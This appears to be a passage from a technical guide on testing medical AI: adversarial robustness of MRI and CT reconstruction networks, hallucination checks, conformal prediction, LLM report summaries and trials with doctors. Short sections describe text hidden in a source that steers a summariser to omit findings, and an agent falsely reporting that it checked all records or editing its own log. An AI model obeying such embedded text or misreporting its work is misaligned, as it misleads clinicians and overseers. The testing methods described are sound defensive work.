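| Condition | Example for images | Example for summaries | What a failure reveals |
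|---|---|---|---|
| Another scanner, site or patient group | Scans from a hospital that supplied no training data | Notes from that hospital | The system relies on features specific to its training data |
| Less data | More skipped samples or a lower dose | Only half of the notes | The point at which the system starts to guess |
| Rare features | An inserted lesion of unusual shape | An unusual drug | The prior replaces rare things with common ones |
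| Missing or unreadable files | A failed receiver coil | A drug chart that does not open | The system fills gaps without warning |
| Contradictory sources | A patient who moved during the scan | Warfarin stopped in the notes but active on the chart | The system hides the conflict |
| Inputs altered on purpose | A tiny change chosen to do the most damage | One changed word, or text meant to steer the model | Small parts of the input have too much influence, or too little |

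A drop in accuracy at a new site doesn't prove that the network is at fault. In *Measuring Robustness in Deep Learning Based Compressive Sensing* (2021), Darestani, Chaudhari and Heckel took MRI methods prepared on one collection of knee scans and tested them on knee scans from Stanford. Trained networks, untrained networks and an older method that doesn't use a network all lost a similar amount of accuracy. The older method is affected too because someone has to tune its settings on a particular set of images.

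The tester should therefore run the standard method on the same new cases. Suppose a network's detection rate falls from 90% to 84% at a new hospital, while the standard method's falls from 82% to 77%. The network lost 6 points and the standard method lost 5, so the new scans are harder for both, and only about 1 point of the network's loss is specific to it. The two methods' losses aren't always this similar. In the experiment by Bhadra and colleagues, the U-Net's SSIM was lower for children than for adults, but total variation's was not. The type of image can also matter, as sFRC flagged more of the CT networks' patches in sharp images than in smooth ones.

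Image reconstruction networks need testing with both more and fewer samples per scan than they received in training. Antun, Renna and colleagues (2020), in *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction and the potential costs*, found that some networks produced worse images when given more samples. This matters because some scanners let the operator change the sampling for every scan.

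Whether a method preserves a rare feature depends on the feature's position as well as its shape. When Darestani and colleagues inserted small artificial features into images, each method tended to lose them in particular regions. The networks recovered small real abnormalities better than the older, conventional method did, so conventional methods don't necessarily preserve unfamiliar detail better.

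The tester can remove or damage each type of file in turn and count how many summaries mention the gap. If Mrs K's drug chart doesn't open, her summary should say that the chart was unavailable. A summariser that relies on an old letter instead might list warfarin as a current drug. If two sources disagree, a summary that gives both versions with their dates lets the family doctor find out which is right.

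### How a tiny change can alter an image

The two-pixel scanner from earlier recorded only the sum of the pixels. Suppose a better scanner also records the left pixel minus the right one, multiplied by 0.01. The image (10, 0) then gives the measurements 10 and 0.1, and the image (0, 10) gives 10 and −0.1. A method that exactly inverts the scanner recovers both images, but a change of 0.2 in the second measurement turns one image into the other. The images are 14.1 apart, so the method magnifies the change about 70 times.

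Ignoring the weak measurement and returning (5, 5) for both patients would be stable, but nobody could tell the patients apart. *The troublesome kernel* (2020) shows that this conflict is general ("kernel" is another name for the null space). If a method reconstructs two objects to within an error η, and their measurements differ by δ, then

magnification ≥ (distance between the objects − 2η) / δ.

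In the example, an error of 1 still gives a magnification of at least 60. A method that correctly reproduces differences the scanner barely records must be unstable, and some inputs will make it add or remove features.

To look for instability in a network, Antun and colleagues search for a change r to the image that makes

½‖N(y + f(r)) − N(y)‖² − ½λ‖r‖²

as large as possible. Here N is the network, y the measurements and f the forward model. The first term rewards a large change in the output, and the second penalises a large change in the input, with λ setting the balance. The software starts with a small random change, calculates which adjustment would raise the score, makes it and repeats. It can get stuck at a local peak, so a failed search doesn't prove that the network is stable.

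### What Antun and colleagues found

The researchers tested six networks that other groups had published in 2017 and 2018. They searched for tiny changes that would cause harm, added clearly visible details such as letters and card symbols, and varied the number of samples.

| Network | Worst tiny change found | Inserted details | More samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep MRI | False structures | Kept | Better images |
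| AUTOMAP (MRI) | Noise-like damage that hides a detail | Kept | Cannot accept them |
| MRI-VN | Misleading artefacts | Partly lost | No improvement |
| DAGAN (MRI) | Not described | Badly blurred | Worse images |
| Med 50 (CT) | Severe artefacts | Not described | Worse images |
| Ell 50 (CT) | Not described | Lost | Much worse images |

For Deep MRI, the largest change to the input produced an image that a clinician would reject as impossible. The smallest change was more dangerous because it was invisible in the input but produced a false structure that would be hard to recognise. The same network preserved letters and symbols that it had never seen in training. Passing a test with inserted lesions is therefore weak evidence of stability, so the tester needs to try both inserted lesions and altered inputs.

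Ell 50's failure is less surprising because its developers trained it only on images of ellipses. All six networks are now old, and the results matter mainly because they started a dispute that continues.

### Do such changes arise in practice?

The first version of *On instabilities of deep learning in image reconstruction* (2019) left open whether harmful changes to the input were rare. In the 2020 version, Antun and colleagues took a change that produced false structure in the image and added random noise a quarter as large. The false structure remained. They concluded that instabilities are "not necessarily rare events", because changes close to a harmful one are also harmful, and the probability that one of them occurs is above zero.

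A probability above zero can still be negligible. In the two-pixel example, if the noise in the second measurement has a standard deviation of 0.1, it would shift the measurement by 0.2 or more towards the wrong image in 2.3% of scans. With a standard deviation of 0.02, this would practically never happen. Random noise very rarely matches one particular pattern, as in the earlier example of a scan with 100,000 measurements. Antun and colleagues point out that patient movement and faulty equipment are harder to rule out because their errors aren't random.

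Genzel, Macdonald and März (2020), in *Solving Inverse Problems With Deep Neural Networks*, tested more than 25 networks. In every scenario, they found networks at least as robust to worst-case changes as total variation, a method with mathematical stability guarantees, though they do not claim that every network is stable. They also found that training on noiseless data could make a network unstable, and that adding random noise to the training measurements was an effective remedy. They suspect that a lack of such noise explains the earlier failures, but this can't be the whole explanation, since Antun and colleagues report that AUTOMAP's training data did contain added noise.

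Antun and colleagues had searched for changes that harmed a network and then applied them to an older method, which was hardly affected. Darestani and colleagues found a problem with this comparison when they searched separately for each method, using ten knee images. Changes designed for the older method damaged its images but only mildly affected a U-Net's, and the reverse was also true. The search may come closer to the worst case for one method than for another, so their experiment can't show which is most robust.

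The most recent evidence for instability comes from *Triggering hallucinations in model-based MRI reconstruction via adversarial perturbations* by Buğday, Saeys and Peck (2026). They looked for tiny input changes that would make two networks draw a short white line in the middle of a brain or knee image. The average PSNR between the original and altered inputs was 50 to 62 dB, depending on the network and data, so the inputs looked the same. The average between the two reconstructions was only 26 to 42 dB. The damage often extended far beyond the line, adding false grooves to the brain and changing the shape of knee joints.

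Buğday and colleagues then compared each network's output with a total variation image made from the same measurements. PSNR, SSIM and a third error score had almost the same range for altered and unaltered scans, so none could reliably identify the altered ones.

They conclude that noise alone may cause such errors, but they tested only changes designed to cause them. They also assumed that total variation would be stable and did not search for changes designed to harm it. They acknowledge that researchers have no consensus. *On The Role of K-Space Acquisition in MRI Reconstruction Domain-Generalization* (2025) uses worst-case changes to the sampling pattern to train more robust networks. It describes these changes as an upper limit on variation, not a simulation of a real scanner fault.

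The experiments show that tiny changes to the input can cause harmful errors in many networks, but they don't measure how often a scanner produces such changes. A tester can measure this for her own system by scanning a phantom repeatedly. If a lesion remains visible in all 299 processed scans, she can say with 95% confidence that ordinary noise removes it less than 1% of the time, though only for that phantom and those settings. She needs to test scans with movement or a failed coil separately. The theorem by Iagaru and colleagues showed that even a stable result can contain false details.

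### Altered radiology reports

A tiny change to a summariser's input can be a single word. Paschali, Aali and colleagues (2026) changed the conclusions of CT and MRI reports and asked six language models to explain them to patients, in *Adversarial Evaluation of Large Language Models for Patient-Friendly Radiology Report Summarization*. One type of edit replaced up to 16 terms, using a list of 247 terms checked by a radiologist. For example, "mild" thickening of the gallbladder wall became "severe", and "no evidence" of inflammation became "cannot exclude". The other removed up to three of the most important points.

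The models saw only the altered report, so a good summary had to follow the changes. The researchers used 300 reports, five kinds and levels of edit and two prompts, which gave 18,000 altered summaries. An LLM judge, GPT-5, scored all of them on four questions:

- Factual faithfulness: did the summary keep every unaltered finding, with its location, severity and certainty?
- Certainty: did it keep the report's degree of doubt?
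- Sensitivity: did it reflect the edits fully, partly or not at all?
- Hallucination: did it add a finding, description or recommendation?

The table gives results for replaced terms with the shorter prompt.

| Summariser | Factually faithful | With a hallucination |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 86% | 30% |
| MedGemma | 71% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70% | 36% |
| Qwen 3 | Under 50% | 61% |
| Llama 3.1 | Under 50% | 66% |

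GPT-5-mini preserved the degree of certainty in 85% of its summaries. It fully reflected the edits in only 39% and partly in another 43%. It missed 8% of changes to the name of a disease, but 22% of changes in certainty and 24% of changes in anatomy. It missed 24 of 46 changes involving the word "suspicious", which can determine whether a patient has a biopsy. Some of these misses may be the judge's errors, because the software counted a change as missed if the term did not appear in the judge's list of differences.

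The models did much better when the edits removed whole points, and GPT-5-mini fully reflected 87% of those edits. This is weak evidence of robustness, because a model will normally leave out a finding that isn't in its input. The test doesn't show whether a summariser would detect that part of a report is missing.

Two resident radiologists also rated 105 summaries, all written by GPT-5-mini with the shorter prompt. Paschali and colleagues measured agreement with a macro F1 score. For each possible answer, F1 is twice the number of cases where both raters gave that answer, divided by the total number of times they gave it. The macro score is the average of these F1 values. Unlike kappa, it doesn't correct for chance. If two raters answered independently of the cases, their expected score would be at most about 0.5 with two possible answers and 0.33 with three.

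| Question | Two radiologists | GPT-5 and each radiologist | Highest expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual faithfulness | 0.54 | 0.52 and 0.59 | 0.5 |
| Certainty | 0.50 | 0.54 and 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Hallucination | 0.46 | 0.52 and 0.52 | 0.5 |
| Sensitivity | 0.61 | 0.61 and 0.59 | 0.33 |

As Paschali and colleagues conclude, the judge agreed with the radiologists about as well as the radiologists agreed with each other, but on three of the four questions this agreement was close to chance. The human ratings clearly support only the sensitivity scores.

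The judge's hallucination rates may well be too low. At least two of the three assessors found a hallucination in 66 of the 105 summaries, or 63% (95% confidence interval 53% to 71%), while the judge's rate for the same model and prompt was 30%. One reason could be that the judge's instructions excluded any invented detail that also appeared in the summary of the unaltered report. Of the 100 hallucinations in the 66 summaries, 45 were unsupported recommendations for follow-up, and only two were invented diseases.

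The ranking of the models is also less certain than it looks. GPT-5, one of the two judges, comes from the same company as the winner, GPT-5-mini. When MedGemma was the judge, MedGemma came first for faithfulness, and Qwen 3 was among the top three despite its poor score from GPT-5. Paschali and colleagues nevertheless describe the two judges' rankings as consistent.

A hospital could still copy the method, which needs no new patients. It should also score the summaries of unaltered reports, because otherwise nobody can tell how many of the errors came from the edits.

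### Instructions hidden in a source

A language model receives both its instructions and the document as text, so it may follow a sentence in the document as if it were an instruction. The writer of a referral letter, an attachment or a web page could exploit this to make a summary leave out an unwelcome finding. The reader would see a fluent summary with no sign of the omission.

Paschali and colleagues altered medical content but did not embed instructions, so their error rates don't estimate the risk from embedded instructions. To measure that risk, a tester needs pairs of documents that differ only in the embedded instructions, and she should keep them away from live records. She then checks both summaries for the same key facts and for unsupported statements.

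Models can also give different answers to the same input, so she should summarise each clean document twice. If the key facts differ in 3% of the clean pairs and 9% of the pairs with steering text, the steering text accounts for about 6 percentage points. Ideally, the summary keeps every key fact and warns the reader that the document contains text addressed to the model. Passing the test shows only that the model handles the kinds of text tested, and an attacker can try others.

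### An agent's summary of its own work

An AI agent carries out a task in several steps, such as searching files and running software, and usually ends with a summary of what it did. This summary can contain the same kinds of errors as a summary of a patient's hospital stay. Suppose an agent has to check 40 records but can't open nine of them. If it reports that it checked all 40, its summary makes an unsupported claim and omits the fact that nine records weren't read.

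An agent's summary of its own work should be checked against a log of its actions and the files as it left them. A second model that reads only the summary can't find what the summary leaves out. Separate software has to record the log, because an agent that can edit the log could repeat a false claim from its summary there. The key facts to check include failed steps, actions outside the task and changes that are hard to undo.

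Routine tasks are a poor test because usually nothing goes wrong. The tester should include tasks the agent can't finish and count how often it reports the failure. That rate should be calculated from the failed tasks only, just as the rate of erased lesions is calculated only from patients who have a lesion.

### Reporting results by condition

Each row of the test matrix needs its own result, with the number of cases and a confidence interval. Suppose a tester checks a CT network on 450 patients, each with one lesion.

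| Condition | Lesions lost | Rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, familiar scanner | 6 of 300 | 2% | 1% to 4% |
| Adults, new scanner | 5 of 100 | 5% | 2% to 11% |
| Children | 10 of 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| All patients | 21 of 450 | 4.7% | |

The overall rate depends mostly on how many adults the tester happened to include. For a children's hospital, the third row is the relevant result. If the system crashed on or rejected some cases, they also belong in the table, because leaving them out could hide the hardest inputs.

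An average can also hide effects in opposite directions. In the radiology study, the longer prompt made summaries worse at reflecting replaced terms (odds ratio 0.84) and better at reflecting removed points (1.17), so overall it seemed to make no difference (0.96). Which prompt a hospital should choose depends on which of these edits worries it more.

Testers should report the worst group's result next to any average, but with many small groups, one will often look bad by chance. If a system fails on 5% of cases in every group and a tester checks 20 groups of 20 patients, there is a 79% chance that at least one group will show a failure rate of 15% or more. The tester should therefore test the worst group again with new patients before concluding that the system works less well for that group.

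## Judging one output when no reference exists

The tests described so far rely on a reference the tester already has, such as a full scan, an inserted lesion or a list of key facts. A radiologist reading one patient's processed scan has none of these, but she does have the scanner's measurements. Similarly, a family doctor reading a summary may have the record it was made from. Software can compare the output with these sources, or run the system several times and look for differences between the outputs.

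### Putting an image back through the forward model

To measure how well an output fits the measurements y after passing through the forward model f, *Dual Ascent Diffusion for Inverse Problems* (2025) uses the score

r = ‖y − f(output)‖² − expected noise energy,

where the last term is the average squared mismatch that noise alone would cause. A score near zero is good. A large positive score means that the output contradicts the data, and a very negative one can mean that the method has fitted the noise.

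A single total can hide a small contradiction. In the earlier example of a scan with 100,000 measurements and a noise standard deviation of 1, the squared mismatch averages 100,000 and varies between scans with a standard deviation of about 450. A false lesion that changes the measurements by a vector of length 6 adds only 36 to it. It is more sensitive to test one suspicious spot at a time, by removing it from the image and running the forward model again. If the fit gets clearly better, the data contradict the spot. If the fit doesn't change, the measurements can't show whether the spot is real. (The editing procedure of Iagaru and colleagues uses the same idea.)

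Gätzner and Kirschner (2026), in *Principled Confidence Estimation for Deep Computed Tomography*, set the limit for a CT scan without guessing how much mismatch to allow. The scanner records one viewing angle at a time. Before each new angle, a network reconstructs an image from the earlier ones, and the software calculates how improbable the new data would be if that image were correct. It adds up these values, as negative log-likelihoods, to get β. An image x then remains plausible if

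L(x) ≤ β + log(1/δ),

where L(x) is the negative log-likelihood of all the data for that image and δ is the accepted risk of excluding the true one. For a risk of 5%, the extra allowance is about 3. A network that predicts the next angle well gives a lower β and so rules out more images. The guarantee holds for the particular object in the scanner and at whatever point the scan stops, but it depends on a correct forward model.

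Neither method can detect invented content in the null space, such as the output (2, 8) in the two-pixel example. *HalluGen* shows the same problem in 1,450 brain MRI slices. The researchers simulated low-quality scans, restored them with a diffusion model, and made the model draw false features in chosen regions. Some of these features contradicted the data, and others were consistent with it.

| Restored region | Mismatch with the data | Error in the image |
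|---|---|---|
| No deliberate false feature | 0.006 | 0.022 |
| False feature that contradicts the data | 0.039 | 0.058 |
| False feature that fits the data | 0.003 | 0.041 |

The third kind of region fits the data better than the ordinary restoration, so a consistency check would rank the false image higher, even though its image error is nearly twice as large. The researchers produced both kinds on purpose, so their numbers don't show how often each occurs in practice.

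### Drawing many reconstructions

If a network returns a different image on each run, software can generate 100 images from the same measurements and map how much each pixel varies. *High Volume Rate 3D Ultrasound Reconstruction with Diffusion Models* (2025) also describes a composite that takes each pixel from a randomly chosen image, which looks noisy wherever the images differ. Other methods train a network to predict a range of values for each pixel.

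Such maps can point to real errors. In an MRI example from *QUTCC* (2025), two networks each added a feature that was not in the reference, and both marked that area as highly uncertain. *Pixelwise Uncertainty Quantification of Accelerated MRI Reconstruction* (2026) reports that its predicted uncertainty resembled the actual error in brain and knee scans. In *Trustworthy MRI Reconstruction via Bayesian Uncertainty Quantification with Sparsity Prior Models* (2026), which uses handwritten priors, uncertainty and error both rose as the scan skipped more samples.

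A correlation between an uncertainty map and the error is weaker evidence than it seems, because both tend to be larger near edges. Wen, Ahmad and Schniter (2024) complain in *Task-Driven Uncertainty Quantification in Inverse Problems via Conformal Prediction* that the maps often show little besides edges. They also point out that two different situations can give the same map. All the reconstructions of a knee may show a torn cartilage with slightly different noise, or some may show a tear and others none. A radiologist who looks at several reconstructions can tell these situations apart.

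Agreement among the images means little if they all come from the same wrong prior. Suppose a network draws a liver lesion in 5% of its images of a patient. With 20 images, there is a 36% chance that none shows it. If the disease was so rare in the training data that the network draws it once in 1,000 images, there is about a 90% chance that none of 100 images shows it. The map will then show no uncertainty where the lesion would be, even if this patient has one. Iagaru and colleagues warn that badly calibrated uncertainty can make hallucinations look like high-confidence features.

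In *Do Bayesian imaging methods report trustworthy probabilities?*, Thong, Kemajou Mbakam and Pereyra (2024) tested whether the spread of such images is realistic. They blurred small photographs, added noise, and used each of five methods to generate many restorations. They used these restorations to build a region that should contain the original photograph 90% of the time, then counted how often it did over 2,500 trials.

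| Method | PSNR (dB) | Originals inside the 90% region |
|---|---|---|
| Older model with a Gaussian prior | 30.1 | 0.0% |
| Total variation | 31.7 | 100.0% |
| Simple learned prior (CRR) | 32.0 | 91.7% |
| Prior from a denoising network (PnP-ULA) | 33.0 | 90.7% |
| Diffusion model (DDRM) | 43.0 | 0.0% |

The diffusion model had by far the best PSNR, but its region never contained the original. The two results near 90% are also less impressive than they look. When the target rose from 80% to 99.9%, PnP-ULA's coverage rose only from 89.6% to 94.7%, so coverage had to equal the target at some point in that range.

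This is a severe test because it covers all the pixels at once. If the errors in 9,216 pixels were independent, a spread only 5% too small would bring coverage close to zero. A map with 0% coverage may still be useful for finding a lesion, but nobody should read "90%" on such a map as a probability without testing it on cases with references.

### Linking and repeating summaries

For a summary, the nearest equivalent to the forward model is a link from each claim to its source passage. Software can confirm that a quoted passage exists in the record. If Mrs K's summary includes an instruction for her doctor to restart warfarin in a week, the lack of a passage to link to is a warning.

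A link to a real passage can still mislead if the passage is out of date. For example, "Takes warfarin 3 mg daily" may link correctly to a letter written before the bleeding. The software should therefore show the date of each passage and search the record for later passages about the same drug. An entailment check can help find linked passages that don't support their claims.

Links from a summary's claims to the source record can't reveal an omission. Listing the passages that no claim links to may help, but in a long record most of them will be unimportant. Limiting the list to passages about items in the specification, such as stopped drugs and planned tests, would make it short enough to read.

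Software can also summarise the same record several times. If each summary has an independent 30% chance of leaving out that warfarin was stopped, the chance that five summaries all leave it out is about 0.2%. A fact that appears in some summaries but not others is worth checking as a possible omission. But if the drug chart never loaded, all five will leave out the warfarin.

A model can repeat a false statement as consistently as a true one. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) asked language models short trivia and science questions, then repeated each question 15 times. They called an error self-consistent if every answer had the same wrong meaning. They tested semantic entropy, a method that groups answers by meaning and measures how much they vary. Its AUC for detecting errors was 0.82 to 0.92 when the answers varied, depending on the model and the questions.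 For self-consistent errors it was 0.36 to 0.54, which is close to guessing or worse.

The scores are low partly because Tan and colleagues selected errors that don't vary. More worryingly, they found that larger models made fewer varying errors but about as many self-consistent ones, or slightly more. Comparing repeated outputs would then catch a smaller share of the errors that remain. Ganesh and Shokri (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, conclude that such methods detect consistency, not correctness. The methods can also flag a true fact as an error, since a minor fact may appear in only some summaries when space is short. *SAC3* (2023) had already argued that consistency is neither necessary nor sufficient for truth.

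A second model may help catch errors that one model repeats. Qwen2.5-14B repeatedly made the same error on some questions, and Llama3.1-70B repeatedly made that error on only 9.6% of them. But these models answered from memory. Two summarisers that read the same outdated drug list may make the same error more often, because the error comes from the list.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into a margin for a new case. It works with any system and doesn't assume a particular distribution of errors. Suppose a tester wants a margin for the contrast of a spot in a denoised liver scan. For a 90% target, she

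1. collects 99 calibration cases that have a reference and that nobody used for training,
2. calculates an error score for each, here the difference between the contrast in the output and in the reference,
3. sorts the scores and takes the 90th smallest as the margin, and
4. reports the contrast in each new output plus or minus this margin.

If the 90th smallest error is 5 HU and a new output shows a contrast of 0, the interval runs from −5 to 5 HU. A lesion 20 HU darker than the liver has a contrast of −20 HU, which is outside that interval.

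The method works because, if the new case comes from the same population as the 99 calibration cases, its error is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has at least a 90% chance of being no larger than the 90th smallest calibration error. In general, with n calibration cases and a target probability of 1 − α, the margin is the calibration error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (1 − α)(n + 1) rounded up.

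The 90% coverage is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new patients. Once a hospital has calibrated its system on a particular set of 99 cases, the true coverage is usually between about 83% and 95%. More calibration cases narrow this range. A new scanner or a different mix of patients removes the guarantee.

Even perfect average coverage can leave out the patients who matter most. Suppose 2% of patients have a lesion and the network erases every lesion.

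| | Patients | Interval contains the true contrast | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a lesion | 200 | 0 | 0% |
| Without a lesion | 9,800 | 9,000 | 91.8% |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 | 90% |

The calibration set would not reveal this because it would contain only about two patients with lesions. Their 20 HU errors would be among the nine scores above the margin, and the method does not use the sizes of those nine scores. Wen and colleagues explain that a guarantee for each individual image is generally impossible.

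### Coverage by group and by task

The tester can provide a guarantee for each group by calibrating each group separately. This is straightforward for groups that the hospital can recognise before the scan, such as children or patients on a certain scanner. It is harder for patients with lesions, because the hospital doesn't yet know who has one. One solution is to calculate one margin for patients with lesions and another for those without, then use the larger one for everybody.

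In the example, the margin might be 22 HU for patients with lesions and 5 HU for the rest. A clean-looking output would then have an interval from −22 to 22 HU, which includes a lesion of 20 HU. The interval should include it, because the network erases such lesions. The drawback is the number of cases required. A 90% margin needs at least nine patients with lesions, and with only nine, the margin is the largest of their errors. At a prevalence of 2%, finding 99 patients with lesions would take about 4,950 random patients.

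Wen and colleagues changed what the interval describes. In place of pixel values, they used the output of a second network that estimates the probability of a torn meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee. The interval should contain the probability this network would have given for the full scan. To adapt its width to the patient, they reconstruct each image 32 times, run the classifier on all 32, and use the score

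|result for the full scan − average of the 32 results| / standard deviation of the 32 results.

The margin for a new image is the image's standard deviation multiplied by the conformal limit for this score, so it grows when the reconstructions disagree about the tear. A second version uses the upper and lower ends of the 32 results.

The interval can also determine when to stop scanning. In a simulation on knee data, the scanner started at 16-fold acceleration and added measurements until the 99% interval was narrower than 0.1 or the scan was complete. The last column gives the largest error in each knee, measured from the middle of the interval and averaged over knees.

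| Width of the interval | Average acceleration | Coverage | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same for every image | 2.0 | 99.1% | 0.032 |
| Based on the standard deviation | 5.2 | 99.2% | 0.020 |
| Based on the upper and lower ends | 6.8 | 98.7% | 0.044 |

Adapting the interval made the scan much faster on average, because most images needed few measurements. The fastest version had the largest errors. The test covered only eight knees, and Wen and colleagues say the method is not ready for clinical use.

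A narrow interval can still mislead a tester, because it describes the classifier's answer, and the classifier might miss a tear even on the full scan. The conformal guarantee also applies to each round of scanning separately, but the protocol stops at the first round that gives a narrow interval, so the guarantee may not hold for the interval it stops on. The method of Gätzner and Kirschner avoids this problem because its guarantee holds at every stopping point.

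*Minimax Multi-Target Conformal Prediction with Applications to Imaging Inverse Problems* (2025) describes other methods that estimate the PSNR or SSIM an output would get if there were a reference. Erasing a lesion barely changes these scores, so a narrow interval for either one would give little assurance that the output kept the lesion.

### CHEM

The Conformal Hallucination Estimation Metric, which *CHEM* introduced in December 2025, applies conformal prediction to texture. It describes an image with wavelets, small wave patterns that each capture detail of a certain size at a certain place, or with shearlets, which also suit long edges in different directions. Each pattern has a coefficient that gives its strength. To score a network, the tester

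1. estimates a first margin for every coefficient from one set of images,
2. adjusts the margins on a second set until each contains the true coefficient with a chosen probability, 99% in the experiments (this is conformalised quantile regression),
3. compares outputs with references in a third set and counts only the part of each error that exceeds its margin, and
4. caps these excesses, at 1 in the experiments, and averages them.

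If a coefficient has a margin of 4, an error of 3 counts as 0 and an error of 4.6 counts as 0.6.

Wavelets help because they concentrate a structured feature in a few coefficients. Suppose a false feature has a total strength of 12, measured as the square root of the sum of squares. If it is spread evenly over four coefficients, it changes each by 6, which exceeds the margin, but if it is spread evenly over 144, it changes each by only 1 and is not detected.

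Step 3 needs references, so CHEM can't judge a new patient's scan. A hospital can use CHEM beforehand to choose a network and to learn which kinds of false detail that network tends to add.

The first experiment used galaxy images from CANDELS, a survey of more than 250,000 galaxies. The researchers trained three networks to remove blur, using 10,000 images for training and 2,232 others for testing. A U-Net with 7.8 million parameters, trained on squared error, produced distinct false textures. SUNet, with 99 million parameters, and Learnlets, with 21,673, produced no noticeable false textures. Learnlets had a mean squared error similar to the U-Net's but a much better CHEM score. After a certain point in training, the U-Net's error kept falling while its CHEM score got worse, so a developer who tracks only the error may train for too long.

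The second experiment used existing methods to enlarge ordinary photographs fourfold. A diffusion method called DPS did well on mean squared error but had some of the worst individual CHEM scores, while the reverse was true of a network called RAM. A 99% margin requires at least 99 independent calibration cases. This experiment used 200 patches from only 50 photographs, and patches from the same photograph are not independent, so the guarantee is doubtful.

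*CHEM* also compares its maps with the null-space maps of Bhadra and colleagues and with a conformal map of pixel uncertainty. The table shows the share of one image that each map effectively covers.

| Map | Galaxy image | Photograph |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel uncertainty | 98% | 85% |
| Null-space map | 46% | 16% |
| Actual error | 43% | 20% |
| CHEM | 1.5% to 2.7% | 5.7% to 7.9% |

A map that highlights 98% of an image doesn't help a reader decide where to look first, so CHEM's smaller area is useful if it is the right one. But CHEM ignores every error inside its margin, which makes a small area almost inevitable, and nobody had labeled the true hallucinations for comparison. In the galaxy image, the top 1% of pixels on a CHEM map and the top 1% on the uncertainty map overlapped up to 27 times as much as chance would predict, but they still shared less than a quarter of their pixels.

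The paper also tries to explain why U-shaped networks are prone to hallucinate. These networks, which include the U-Net, first reduce an image to a coarse description and then expand it again. The paper proves that a suitable network exists whose largest error is at most

C₁ω(2/m) + C₂/m + C₃t³ / (LK log(K/L))^(1/t),

where m + 1 is the number of pixels along each side, t the total number of pixels, and ω(2/m) the largest change in the scene over a distance of 2/m. L and K describe the network's layers and parameters, and the Cs are constants. The first two terms come from detail too fine for the pixel grid. The third comes from the network's limited size, and grows quickly with the size of the image. A matching lower bound shows that no U-shaped network of a given size can be accurate for every possible input.

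We can learn little about real networks from these bounds. A 256 × 256 image has 65,536 pixels, so doubling the number of parameters would lower the third term by only about 0.001%. The proof concerns the size of errors, but a hallucination must also look plausible. The proof also can't explain the galaxy results, since SUNet is U-shaped too and Learnlets has a similar structure.

### Deciding what to do with one case

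No check on a single case can prove that an output is right, so a hospital needs a rule for what to do when an output is in doubt. The rule should depend on whether the doubt could change the decision named in the specification and whether the original data can settle the doubt.

| Result of the checks | Action | Liver CT | Hospital summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt that affects the decision | Show the output | The interval excludes a lesion of 20 HU | All files loaded and every claim has a supporting passage |
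| A doubt that would not change the decision | Show it with a warning at that place | Reconstructions differ at the edge of a rib | No passage supports a remark about diet |
| A doubt that could change it, and the original may settle it | Show the original beside it | A spot appears in some reconstructions only | The notes and the drug chart disagree about warfarin |
| A doubt that the original can't settle | Measure again | The noisy scan is also unclear | The drug chart did not open |

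If an image clearly contradicts its measurements, the software should withhold it and show a conventional reconstruction instead. For a summary, measuring again means getting the missing chart or calling the ward. A case unlike those in the test set, such as a child scanned on a system tested only on adults, belongs in at least the third row, even if every check passes.

The tester has to set the thresholds using cases that have references, and count the errors the checks miss. Suppose 2% of outputs contain an error that would change the decision, and the checks flag 70% of these and 10% of the rest. Among 10,000 outputs, the checks would flag 1,120, of which 140 would contain such an error, and would miss 60 errors. The error rate among unflagged outputs would be about 0.7%, compared with 2% among all outputs.

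Repeating 1,120 scans to correct 140 errors may be acceptable if each repeat takes a few more minutes in an MRI scanner. Each repeat CT scan adds radiation, so it makes sense to show the original image first and rescan only the patients for whom it doesn't settle the question. Warnings are less burdensome than repeat scans, but they help only if readers act on them, and whether they do needs to be tested with users.

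## Testing the people who act on the output

How often the output is wrong and how often people make wrong decisions after reading it are separate measurements. A doctor can read an accurate summary and still renew a warfarin prescription because she skimmed the line saying the drug was stopped. Another doctor may get a summary with the wrong scan date but book the right scan because she remembers the patient.

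*AI Consilium* (2026), a benchmark for second opinions written by language models, describes three randomised trials in which testing only the model would have led people to expect more from doctors using it. In the first, doctors with access to GPT-4 did not reason significantly better about diagnoses than doctors with conventional resources, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In the second, doctors with GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but needed more time. In the third, from 2026, AI help improved diagnosis, but doctors working with AI did not clearly beat the AI alone.

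### Inserting known errors

To measure what users do with a system's outputs, the tester

1. collects past cases for which experts have agreed on the right decision,
2. prepares two versions of each output, one correct and one with a single known error,
3. randomly assigns users to see the original data, the processed version or both, and randomly picks which version of each output they get,
4. asks them for the decision named in the specification, and
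5. records the decision, the time it took, whether they opened the source and whether they caught the error.

The group with only the original shows how often people make mistakes without the system, and the group with only the output shows how much harm an error does when nobody can check it. The group with both is usually closest to real use, and the log shows how many of its members opened the original. If most of those who missed an error never opened the original, a better link to it might help, but it won't help if they opened it and still missed the error.

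Testers need to record whether someone caught the error separately from whether they made the right decision. Mrs K's doctor might overlook a false restart date for warfarin but still refuse to prescribe the drug because of an old letter about the bleeding. Another doctor might spot the false date, assume it is a typing mistake and prescribe the drug.

The inserted errors should resemble those the system makes. Omissions far outnumbered unsupported sentences in the 450 consultation notes described earlier, so a trial with only false additions would leave out the more common error. The trial should also include correct versions, because a user who distrusts everything would catch every error but overrule many correct outputs.

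Testers have to compromise on how many errors to insert. If 5% of outputs contain an error, it takes 2,000 readings to include 100 errors, and a catch rate of 40% would still have a 95% confidence interval from about 31% to 50%. Raising the share to 30% requires far fewer readings but teaches users to be suspicious. At 10%, 50 doctors could cover the same 100 errors by reading 20 cases each, though the interval would be somewhat wider because readings by the same doctor resemble each other.

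### A false detail in a summary of a car crash

In *AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation*, Sim, Eiger and Kohno (2026) inserted an error into a summary of an event that its readers had already watched. They based this on a well-known 1978 experiment on the misinformation effect, in which misleading information after an event changes how people remember it.

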